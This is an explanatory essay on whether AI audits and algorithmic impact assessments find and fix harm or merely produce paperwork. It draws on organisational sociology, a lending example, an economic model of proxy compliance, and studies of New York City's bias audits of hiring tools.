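# Whether AI audits and impact assessments are substantive or merely documentary

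## What are AI audits and impact assessments, and what would make one substantive?

In an AI audit, someone independent of a system's development evaluates the system, or the organisation that makes or runs it, against stated expectations. An AI impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may harm and what the organisation responsible will do about it. That organisation usually writes the assessment itself, before the system goes into use.

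AI audits and impact assessments began as proposals, and some are now required by law. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires a yearly outside audit of the largest online platforms. Canada requires most federal institutions to complete an impact assessment before they automate decisions. People disagree about whether these checks find harm and lead anyone to fix it, or mostly produce paperwork. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a survey of audit rules by the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, warns of "audit washing", the use of a weak audit to give false assurance about a system. On this view, a bad audit can be worse than none because it excuses the harm it was meant to expose.

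### The kinds of check

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, warns that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (adversarial testing meant to provoke bad outputs) interchangeably, so people who call for the same thing expect different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, draws a more useful distinction between evaluation, which measures or characterises some property of a system or organisation, and verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true. An auditor may do either or both. An auditor who only verifies a company's claim that "we test for bias before every release" learns about the company's habits but not how biased its model is.

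In the table, the developer is the organisation that builds a system and the deployer is the one that uses it on people.

| Check | Who carries it out | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The developer or deployer | Usually before deployment | Its own knowledge of the system, sometimes public comment |
| Model evaluation | Usually the developer, sometimes outside testers | During development and after changes | The model's outputs on test data or test tasks |
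| Internal audit | Employees outside the team that built the system | Mostly before launch | Training data, code, intermediate models, staff |
| Third-party audit | An auditor from outside the organisation | Mostly after deployment | Anything from public outputs to confidential records |
| Certification or conformity assessment | A recognised outside body, or the developer | Before sale, or at intervals to keep a certificate | Largely technical documentation and procedures, sometimes tests |

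Internal auditors have the best view of a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, sets out a procedure in which a dedicated team of employees examines a product before launch, with access to training data and intermediate models that outsiders rarely get. The team's findings can be grounds for abandoning the product. The paper also explains why ordinary quality control can't replace this kind of audit. An AI system can work reliably while breaking the ethical commitments of the company that built it, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably while it pollutes.

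Internal auditors lack independence. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, accept an employee's work as an audit only if the employee is operationally separate from the engineers. If the product team reviews itself, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call this "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. Another difficulty is that organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*.

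Outside auditors have distance from the organisation they audit, but often little access to its systems. Many have only black-box access, which means they can send a system inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its code, its training data or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Danaé Metaxa, the co-author of a book on auditing, is interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* and defines an AI audit as this kind of systematic probing from outside. The audited organisation may still choose and pay a third-party auditor, though some writers wouldn't call such an auditor a third party. The German Marshall Fund calls a contracted auditor a "second party", and Birhane and colleagues count anyone under contract as internal.

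Certification results in a statement that a product, or an organisation's way of working, meets a standard. In a conformity assessment, a company shows that its product meets legal requirements before the product is sold. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer does much of this assessment itself. In certain cases, such as biometric systems, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a "notified body", examines the documentation and procedures.

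None of these labels guarantees that anything specific is examined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does not count a legal provision as requiring evaluation or verification if it sets how often an audit must happen but not what the auditor must examine.

### Where the two forms came from

The impact assessment comes from environmental law, under which US federal agencies must study the effects of a proposed action, and from later versions for privacy and data protection. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, carried the idea over to automated decision systems in public agencies, acknowledging an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for impact statements on predictive policing. Their design, for the AI Now Institute, had five elements:

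- The agency assesses its own existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias.
- It arranges for outside researchers to review those systems over time.
- It publishes its systems and assessments before it acquires anything new.
- It invites public comment.
- Government gives affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

Reisman and colleagues faulted Europe's data protection assessments because organisations do not share them with the public and no outside researcher reviews them. A regime that requires only a self-assessment leaves out the other four elements they proposed, none of which an organisation can complete alone.

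AI audits take their name from accounting and much of their method from field experiments on discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these experiments back to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large studies in which real people went looking for homes, which showed how widely landlords and sellers discriminated against Black applicants. Researchers later moved to written applications. In the best-known case, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four systematically varied résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements.

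All these studies measured what landlords and employers did, regardless of their written policies, but their scope was narrow. Of the more than 100 hiring experiments that Quillian and colleagues analysed, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, although a good deal of further discrimination happened after that point.

### One loan-scoring system, three checks

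Suppose a bank builds a model that scores loan applicants and refuses those below a cut-off. Two thousand people apply, half established residents and half recent immigrants. In each group, 800 would repay and 200 would default. Every established resident has a domestic credit record, but only half of the immigrants do. Immigrants without a record are as likely to repay as those with one. Before it had the model, the bank lent to anyone with a record and no one else.

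A documentary check establishes only that records, policies or procedures exist. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a bank that uses a model to assess applicants has a fairness policy. The bank passes because it has a policy, signed by the board, that bars nationality as an input to the model and names a responsible officer. The check has some value, since a bank without a policy would fail, but the result does not depend on how the model treats applicants.

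Next an evaluator tests the model on past borrowers, whose repayment history the bank knows. The model would have refused 10 per cent of those who repaid and approved 30 per cent of those who defaulted, and these rates are the same for residents and immigrants. The bank passes again, and this pass is stronger evidence than the earlier one because the error rates would have revealed whether the model misjudged immigrants with credit records.

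An outcome test measures what a system does to people or in the world. Here the evaluator follows all 2,000 applicants and finds that the model gives a failing score to everyone without a credit record.

| | Established residents | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Would repay and have a credit record | 800 | 400 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses them | 80 | 440 |
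| Share of good payers refused | 10% | 55% |

The 440 consist of 40 people with records, the same 10 per cent as before, and all 400 good payers without records. The model test missed those 400 because the bank had never lent to anyone like them, so the test data included no such people.

In practice, the bottom two rows are hard to fill in, because people who are refused a loan leave no repayment history. An evaluator can calculate approval rates without any repayment data, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes of measures of this kind. Here they are 78 per cent for residents and 39 per cent for immigrants. A gap that size would raise suspicion, but the bank could answer that immigrants are worse risks, and nothing in its records would refute that. The bank could settle the matter by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model refuses. If it sampled 100 from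 each group, about 36 residents and about 72 immigrants would repay.

Past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and it is common in lending. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used micro-lending data that included randomly approved loans, which researchers rarely obtain. It found that testing a model on previously accepted clients gives misleading results and tends to make the model look better than it is, because those clients looked safest. Retraining on guesses about how rejected applicants would have behaved brought only modest gains, while correcting the evaluation was more promising. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research in which tests on approved applicants also systematically misrepresented how fair a credit model was across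 all applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that, at a minimum, evaluators should judge a model on the population it will be used on, not the one that supplied its training data.

The bank would have some reason to object, since random lending loses money and default hurts the borrower too. An outcome test of this kind costs far more than reading a policy, which partly explains why it is rarer.

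### From a check to a benefit

The check will help immigrant borrowers only if all six of these steps happen. Someone must choose to examine refused applicants as well as past borrowers (scope), obtain data on how those applicants would have repaid (evidence), and conclude that the model rejects people who would have repaid (finding). Then someone with authority over the product must decide to act (decision), engineers must alter the model or the lending rule (changed system), and more creditworthy immigrants must actually get loans (changed outcome).

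An auditor's work is only part of what makes an audit substantive. Birhane and colleagues describe stages that run from discovering a possible harm, through naming the standard and analysing performance, to communicating the results and advocating for change. Diakopoulos argues that the resulting audit is information that others must understand and use, and that it guarantees nothing. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) is firmer and holds that accountability must include sanctions, but it places the sanction in the advocacy stage, where auditors inform an audience. That is generous, because informing an audience becomes a sanction only when someone in it has power over the company and uses that power.

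As a working definition, an audit or impact assessment is substantive if it could produce an unfavorable result, would detect a real problem, and has consequences if it finds one.

If nobody has said beforehand what would count as failure, almost any audit result can pass, so Bogen recommends that evaluators fix the range of acceptable results before they test. This is harder for an open-ended impact assessment, which exists to find harms that nobody has thought of, because no one can set a threshold for those. Bogen also cautions against settling too early on specific metrics. But such an assessment can still come out badly as long as "do not deploy" remains a possible answer, which is why Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to complete theirs before committing to a system.

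Whether a check "would detect a real problem" depends on the evidence behind the finding. The bank's model test falls short here, even though its arithmetic is sound. A test run under the wrong conditions can also fall short. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99 per cent confidence setting it recommends for public safety work. The testers replied that they had used 80 per cent because that was the default. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing under actual conditions of use over ideal ones, with good reason, since a good result at the recommended setting gives little assurance to people whose local police never changed the default.

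In this definition, "has consequences" is deliberately limited to the decision. Suppose the bank learns about the 440, withdraws the model and goes back to its old rule. The finding has had a consequence, but the 400 good payers without a credit record still get no loan. Only a later look at outcomes can show whether a substantive check also does any good.

Public debate about audits often confuses whether an audit is rigorous with whether anyone acts on it. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their harsh 89-page final report in 2020, the auditors judged the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a serious setback for civil rights. Facebook hired a senior civil rights official, but its chief operating officer said the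 company would not make every change the auditors asked for, and nothing obliged it to. In its account of the case, the German Marshall Fund credits the auditors with real independence but still sees a risk of audit washing.

A check can also fail in the opposite way, by having legal force but little rigour. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme, and the assessor measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against it several times during the period covered, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

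## Why do checks turn into paperwork?

Google's assessor measured the company against Google's own goals, so a good result was very likely. Sociologists described arrangements like this long before software audits existed, and the oldest of the main explanations doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

### Decoupling

An organisation's formal structure consists of its departments, job titles, policies and procedures. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt these structures partly because outsiders expect them, and not only to coordinate daily work, which earlier theories assumed was their purpose. Once the public, the professions and the courts regard a safety office as the mark of a well-run company, a company without one looks negligent. Setting one up brings trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the office makes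 anyone safer.

These structures then get in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation could refuse to adopt the rules, admit that they don't work or promise to reform, but in each case it would lose some of the approval it wanted. Most settle on decoupling, which means keeping formal procedures separate from the actual work. Managers keep the structure and leave professionals to do the job as they see fit. They state goals vaguely or describe activities instead of results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it. Staff play down data on results and sort out practical problems informally.

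A real inspection would put on record the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work, so organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials without checking them, which is more stable and certain. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this good faith as fraudulent, since people committed to keeping up appearances often also work hard to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

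Their theory also predicts that decoupling will be worst where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car and reject it, but it is harder to discredit a high school graduate, so schools drift further from their formal goals than car makers do. The results of AI systems that score people are hard to judge in the same way. In the bank example, the bank's own records did not show that it was refusing 400 immigrants who would have repaid. When a product's effects are this hard to observe, a company can show its procedures much more easily than its results.

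### Making organisations auditable

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of audits to political demands for accountability and control. The London School of Economics, where Power is a professor of accounting, describes the underlying change as a move from direct government to indirect government through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Auditors then examine those controls. They can do so only if the controls leave records, so organisations introduce written procedures and numerical measures to make themselves auditable.

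Power argues that people expect more from audits than they can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with unintended harmful effects. For example, if an auditor asks an AI developer what share of its products went through a fairness review, the developer can raise the figure to 100 per cent by shortening the reviews. This makes the developer easier to audit without making its products fairer.

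Critics have asked how such effects last when so many academics and practitioners complain about them. In his later article *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power looks for the answer in the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace what happened. Keeping the trail produces accounts that an auditor can check and shapes the habits of the people who keep it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power offers this model as a reply to the critics and a possible research agenda.

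### When courts accept the procedure as proof

Both of these accounts treat the law as an external pressure on organisations. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how US employers responded to civil rights law, argued that organisations also change the law. The statutes forbid discrimination but give little detail on what an employer must do to comply. Employers fill the gap with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which managers design with lawsuits and efficiency in mind. These structures spread until they seem normal. Employers' lawyers then cite them in court, and judges start to treat their existence as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes from the organisations it regulates.

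In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, in which a judge infers from a policy or procedure that the employer didn't discriminate, without seriously examining whether the policy or procedure works. Deference grew over time. It was most likely when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions.

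*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports that district court judges deferred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, one of the paper's examples, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Company policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and promised no protection against retaliation. The court accepted that the policy required her to report to him but still ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

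The study also found that employers did almost as well in court with policies that judges accepted without examination as with policies that judges examined and found adequate. Each policy or procedure accepted without examination was associated with about 67 per cent lower odds that the employee won anything, compared with about 70 per cent lower odds for each one examined and found adequate.

Judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues can't exclude this, although they found the link even in rulings where the law bars judges from drawing inferences in the employer's favour. The link was also strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to side with employees. They argue more persuasively that even if judges cite policies only to justify decisions they have already made, employers who read the opinions learn that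 an ineffective policy will protect them.

### Privacy law and impact assessments

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Ari Waldman finds each of Edelman's stages in privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives of firms that sell compliance tools, and watched demonstrations of the tools. When a privacy rule is vague, such as the duty to build privacy into a product's design, compliance staff decide what it means, and they tend to treat it as a matter of avoiding lawsuits and investigations. Other rules clearly prescribe a process, but software can generate the paper trail for it without anyone changing how the company uses data. Waldman counts audits, training courses and paper trails among the symbols that people mistake for real compliance.

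The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* is less pessimistic, and thinks many privacy laws and company privacy programmes are generally a good thing despite their significant shortcomings. Waldman also writes that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and sees a role for them. The disagreement is largely about how much worse off consumers would be without compliance work. Interviews and product demonstrations can't show that, although they can show how companies handle compliance.

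In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) expects these assessments to go the same way, at least at first. In his account, they should make companies consider social harms early and reduce them, and leave a record of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from. Only the company has the information and expertise that an assessment needs, so it will always have some discretion over what goes in. The questions must also be open-ended, which makes the legal duty ambiguous, and Edelman's process begins with this kind of ambiguity.

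Environmental law offers a discouraging precedent. The 1970 US statute that introduced impact assessments set strong environmental goals, but Selbst recounts that the Supreme Court later treated it as essentially a set of procedures. He expects the profit motive and fear of liability to weaken the first aim of AI impact assessments, early action on harm, in the short term. This can happen without bad intent, because technology companies are not organised to deal with social harm. He recommends that legislators require certain minimum outcomes, especially ones that conflict with profit.

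### Proxy compliance as a rational choice

Economists would also expect a company that weighs costs and benefits to let its checks turn into paperwork. If outsiders can't tell a thorough check from a superficial one, the company has little reason to pay for the thorough one.

Suppose that work to reduce harm costs a company 10, including the documents that describe it, while producing the documents alone costs 2. If someone exposes that the company only produced documents, it loses another 20. When the chance of exposure is *p*, producing only the documents costs 2 + 20*p* on average, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above 40 per cent.

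| Chance of exposure | Average cost of a hollow check | Cost of real mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 14 | 10 |

If the loss doubled to 40, mitigation would pay whenever the chance of exposure was above 20 per cent. If courts showed the kind of deference Edelman described and excused half of the exposed companies because their paperwork was in order, the average loss would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to 80 per cent.

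Burnat and Davidson (2026) build a fuller model around the same incentive in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A vendor chooses how auditable to make its AI system and how much to spend on reducing harm. A deployer buys the system only if its auditability meets a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm, a regulator can penalise the vendor only when there is evidence.

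The vendor meets the minimum and stops there, because any further auditability costs money and makes a penalty more likely. Its spending on mitigation depends on how exposed it expects to be. In simplified notation, the level of mitigation is

*e* = (*F* / *k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

up to the point where no harm remains. *F* is the size of the penalty and *k* is how steeply the cost of mitigation rises. *H* is the vendor's exposure through its own records and the deployer's monitoring, and *Δ* is the exposure that independent audits add. Burnat and Davidson define "proxy compliance" as the outcome in which the vendor exactly meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

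Switching costs make this worse. A deployer that has built its work around one vendor's system can't credibly threaten to leave, so it has less use for evidence of harm and monitors less. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing, and society would be best off if the vendor eliminated that risk entirely.

| Setting | Mitigation | Remaining chance of harm |
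|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching costs, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The perfect score in the last row also results partly from how they set up the model. *Δ* stands for the exposure that an audit actually creates, so a large *Δ* by definition means that the audit works. In the example, a *Δ* of about 0.42 would remove all the harm however high the switching costs were, and the last row uses 1. They acknowledge that a third-party audit can itself become proxy compliance. This can happen, for instance, if contracted auditors cater to their clients, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) warn in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. Such an audit adds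 little to *Δ*.

The economic and sociological accounts suggest different remedies. A vendor that weighs the gains from hollow checks against the risk of punishment will respond to a higher penalty or a better chance of detection. In Meyer and Rowan's organisations, people sincerely believe that the procedures work, so they may not think a penalty for hollow checks applies to them. They might respond to evidence about outcomes instead.

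### The case for documentation

Much of the case for writing things down comes from the critics' own work. The simplest argument is that a team that must describe whom a system will affect has to think about people it might otherwise have forgotten, while the system is still easy to change. Selbst notes that advocates of building values into design have argued for decades that values considered early are more likely to survive into the finished product. If the bank in the earlier example had been required to describe its training data, someone would have had to write that every past borrower had a credit record. A careful author might then have asked about applicants without one.

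Documents also give later investigators evidence to examine. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, a case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a company defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its rule against employing relatives, since her husband worked there too. The court read the rule and found that her promotion would not have broken it. It also found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and it ruled for her. It would have been much harder to hold the company to an unwritten custom. Across the whole sample, employees were far more likely to win when a judge examined a structure and found it inadequate, so a written policy can hurt the employer who relies on it if the judge looks closely.

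Selbst still supports impact assessments because the records can teach policymakers which design decisions lead to which harms, even if many companies comply only in part. He also thinks the practice could, over time, help make engineering culture more accountable. But companies write the records, and a company that fears liability has a reason to leave out whatever would be most useful to an investigator.

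A required document makes it easier for employees to raise concerns. An engineer who objects to a launch is easy to dismiss as difficult, but if a mandatory form has to cover the risk, raising it is part of the job. Selbst reports a related argument by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied corporate privacy officers. They argued that companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of ordinary risk analysis, where employees could treat it as a business requirement rather than a political issue. But raising concerns achieves little if the people raising them have no authority. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that employers often created equal-opportunity offices without giving them real power to change anything.

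Testing depends on documents too, because an evaluator needs to know what a system is for, which version is in use and how its users have configured it. When the American Civil Liberties Union and Amazon disagreed about the right confidence setting for testing face recognition, a log of the settings that police forces used would have shown whose test was more relevant.

Documentation has some value even in the proxy-compliance model. Burnat and Davidson show that a higher minimum standard of auditability increases mitigation because it makes harm easier to detect. In the worst case in their example, with no independent audit and a deployer that can't switch at all, doubling the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 raises mitigation from 0.18 to 0.33, a large improvement but still well short of the 0.60 that would remove the harm.

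*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) observes that Edelman's 2016 book, *Working Law*, left open when symbolic structures might be effective. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite suggests part of an answer. Agreements with goals and timetables, for which someone would hold the employer to account, increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and diversity evaluations had little effect. All of these measures generate paperwork, but only the agreements committed the employer to a result that an outsider could check.

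### What evidence would separate the two views

Researchers need to measure how harm changes when documentation rules change while outside scrutiny stays the same. Counting completed assessments would not settle the question, because both sides of the debate expect the files to be complete. Burnat and Davidson suggest comparing similar sectors that adopt a requirement at different times, with credit scoring, medical devices and public-sector hiring among the possible settings. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools might be another.

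If documentation grew while harm stayed the same, the evidence would favor the critics. A modest reduction in harm would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both the defenders' view that writing makes people think and the proxy-compliance model, in which records make harm easier to detect. Researchers could separate these explanations by studying assessments that no outsider will read, where any improvement would have to come from the writing itself or from what colleagues do with it. Dated drafts would also help by showing whether a team wrote its assessment before or after it settled the design, and whether the design then changed.

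Another test would be to give outsiders more access while keeping the documentation rules the same. Burnat and Davidson predict that companies would then spend more on mitigation, and that the gap between the performance vendors report and what outsiders measure would narrow. If the vendors' documents were already accurate, that gap would be small from the start.

Comparisons like these can mislead because sectors with strict rules may have had greater risks, or more capable regulators, before the rules took effect. Better record-keeping also reveals more incidents, so reported incidents can rise while actual harm falls. Researchers would therefore have to measure the harm themselves instead of relying on companies' reports.

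## What did New York City's mandatory hiring-tool audits reveal?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion software and requires employers to publish the audit results, so outsiders can check what the audits measured. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, after earlier attempts to make the algorithms used by city departments more transparent. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules, delayed the start twice and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

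### What the law requires

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool in the city without ensuring that it has had a bias audit and giving the required notices. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate the tool's results for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit's results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

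Many tools fall outside the law because the city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means, including a person's judgement. For example, the law covers a tool if its score counts for 40 per cent of a hiring decision, an interview for 35 per cent and a written test for 25 per cent. The same software would not be covered if its score counted for 35 per cent and the interview for 40 per cent.

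The employer makes this judgement itself. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that job seekers have no formal way to challenge it. The obligations also fall only on employers, most of whom lease their tools from the vendors that build them and hold much of the data. The city has power over employers within its borders, but many vendors are based elsewhere.

Industry helped to keep the definition narrow. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making and on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, mostly providers of audits or related services. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the definition's key phrase, "substantially assist", because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew the drafting history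 said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

The law also sets no passing score for audits. If an audit shows that a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer complies by publishing that result and can keep using the tool. Other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, but other agencies enforce them. The law's supporters expected publicity to reduce bias because job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would look for fairer tools.

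### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

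Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.80, and it would have fallen to 0.78 if the tool had advanced 39 of them. The threshold is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not prove that its hiring is lawful. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no threshold.

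For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of everyone in the data. Employers set their own cut-offs, however, and a tool can look fair with a cut-off at the median and unfair at a higher one. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. An auditor who followed the city's rules exactly would report an impact ratio of 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them were men, so that women advanced at a quarter of the men's rate.

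### Who published an audit?

Wright and colleagues looked for audits as a job seeker would. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates or offered many internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

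Outsiders can't tell how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit broke the law. Some may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs isn't covered. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't treat a missing audit as a violation because they don't know whether the law applies. They can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

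When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. The last said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That is a real change in behaviour, but it is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no law requires an audit of the human reviewers who presumably replaced the tools.

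The few public audits reported only a small number of impact ratios below 0.8. By one count in the paper, there were nine out of 386, though the paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96 per cent, which would mean about 15 were below it. But some auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

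Employers have a reason to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they do. If the city counts one violation per day, an employer that publishes nothing risks at most $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. Published audits may therefore look better than audits as a whole, just as the approved borrowers in the bank example look better than the population they came from, so a rise in published ratios over time would not show that hiring tools had become fairer.

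Job seekers, whom the law relies on to pressure employers, gained little from the audits. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average, and they confused bias audits with pay audits, privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. According to Wright and colleagues, no report contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

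### What the published audits measured

Over 18 months, Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

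In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with Wright's figures than it seems to, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, covering each sex, race and combination, and one low ratio puts it in the 53 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at the breakdowns by sex, by race and by combination. They found a low ratio in 23 per cent of these breakdowns, none of which was by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the low results, applicants from a non-White group did less than four-fifths as well as White applicants. The others showed no clear pattern, and some probably reflect chance in small groups.

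Some employers published unfavourable audit results, which is evidence against the view that the audits were purely whitewash. It is harder to judge how much can be learned about the tools from the published numbers, whether good or bad.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which are records of real candidates the tool had assessed. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data, and 9 per cent didn't make clear which they used. Some of the test data was worthless. In at least one case the auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit would tend to find little bias however biased the real tool was. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

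Historical data has a different weakness, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each. The tenth uses a stricter cut-off for a different kind of job and advances 50 men but only 20 women, a ratio of 0.4. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women advance, a ratio of 0.94. All ten employers, including the tenth, can post that figure.

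Gerchick and colleagues could rarely tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website. They found many identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting Group had produced all of these reports. Pooling data from several employers, which the rules permit, may explain the duplicates, but a reader can't learn from such a report how JetBlue treats applicants.

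The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the comparison group was sometimes not the most selected one because of how DCI combined the data.

The auditors' accounts explain some of this. Vendors often held the data and were reluctant to share it, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made access harder. The city gave so little guidance on sampling that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", one auditor told Groves and colleagues, adding that they would never do so. Some clients believed that bias was impossible because they had not collected data on race or sex. One had no data on sex and assumed that its applicants were half men and half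 women because the national population is. Auditors also described guessing people's race and sex from their names, which the rules forbid.

People in this business also disagreed on what an auditor does. Some interviewees prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that others had audited properly. In a few early audits, another department of the same employer did the work, on the argument that this was independent enough.

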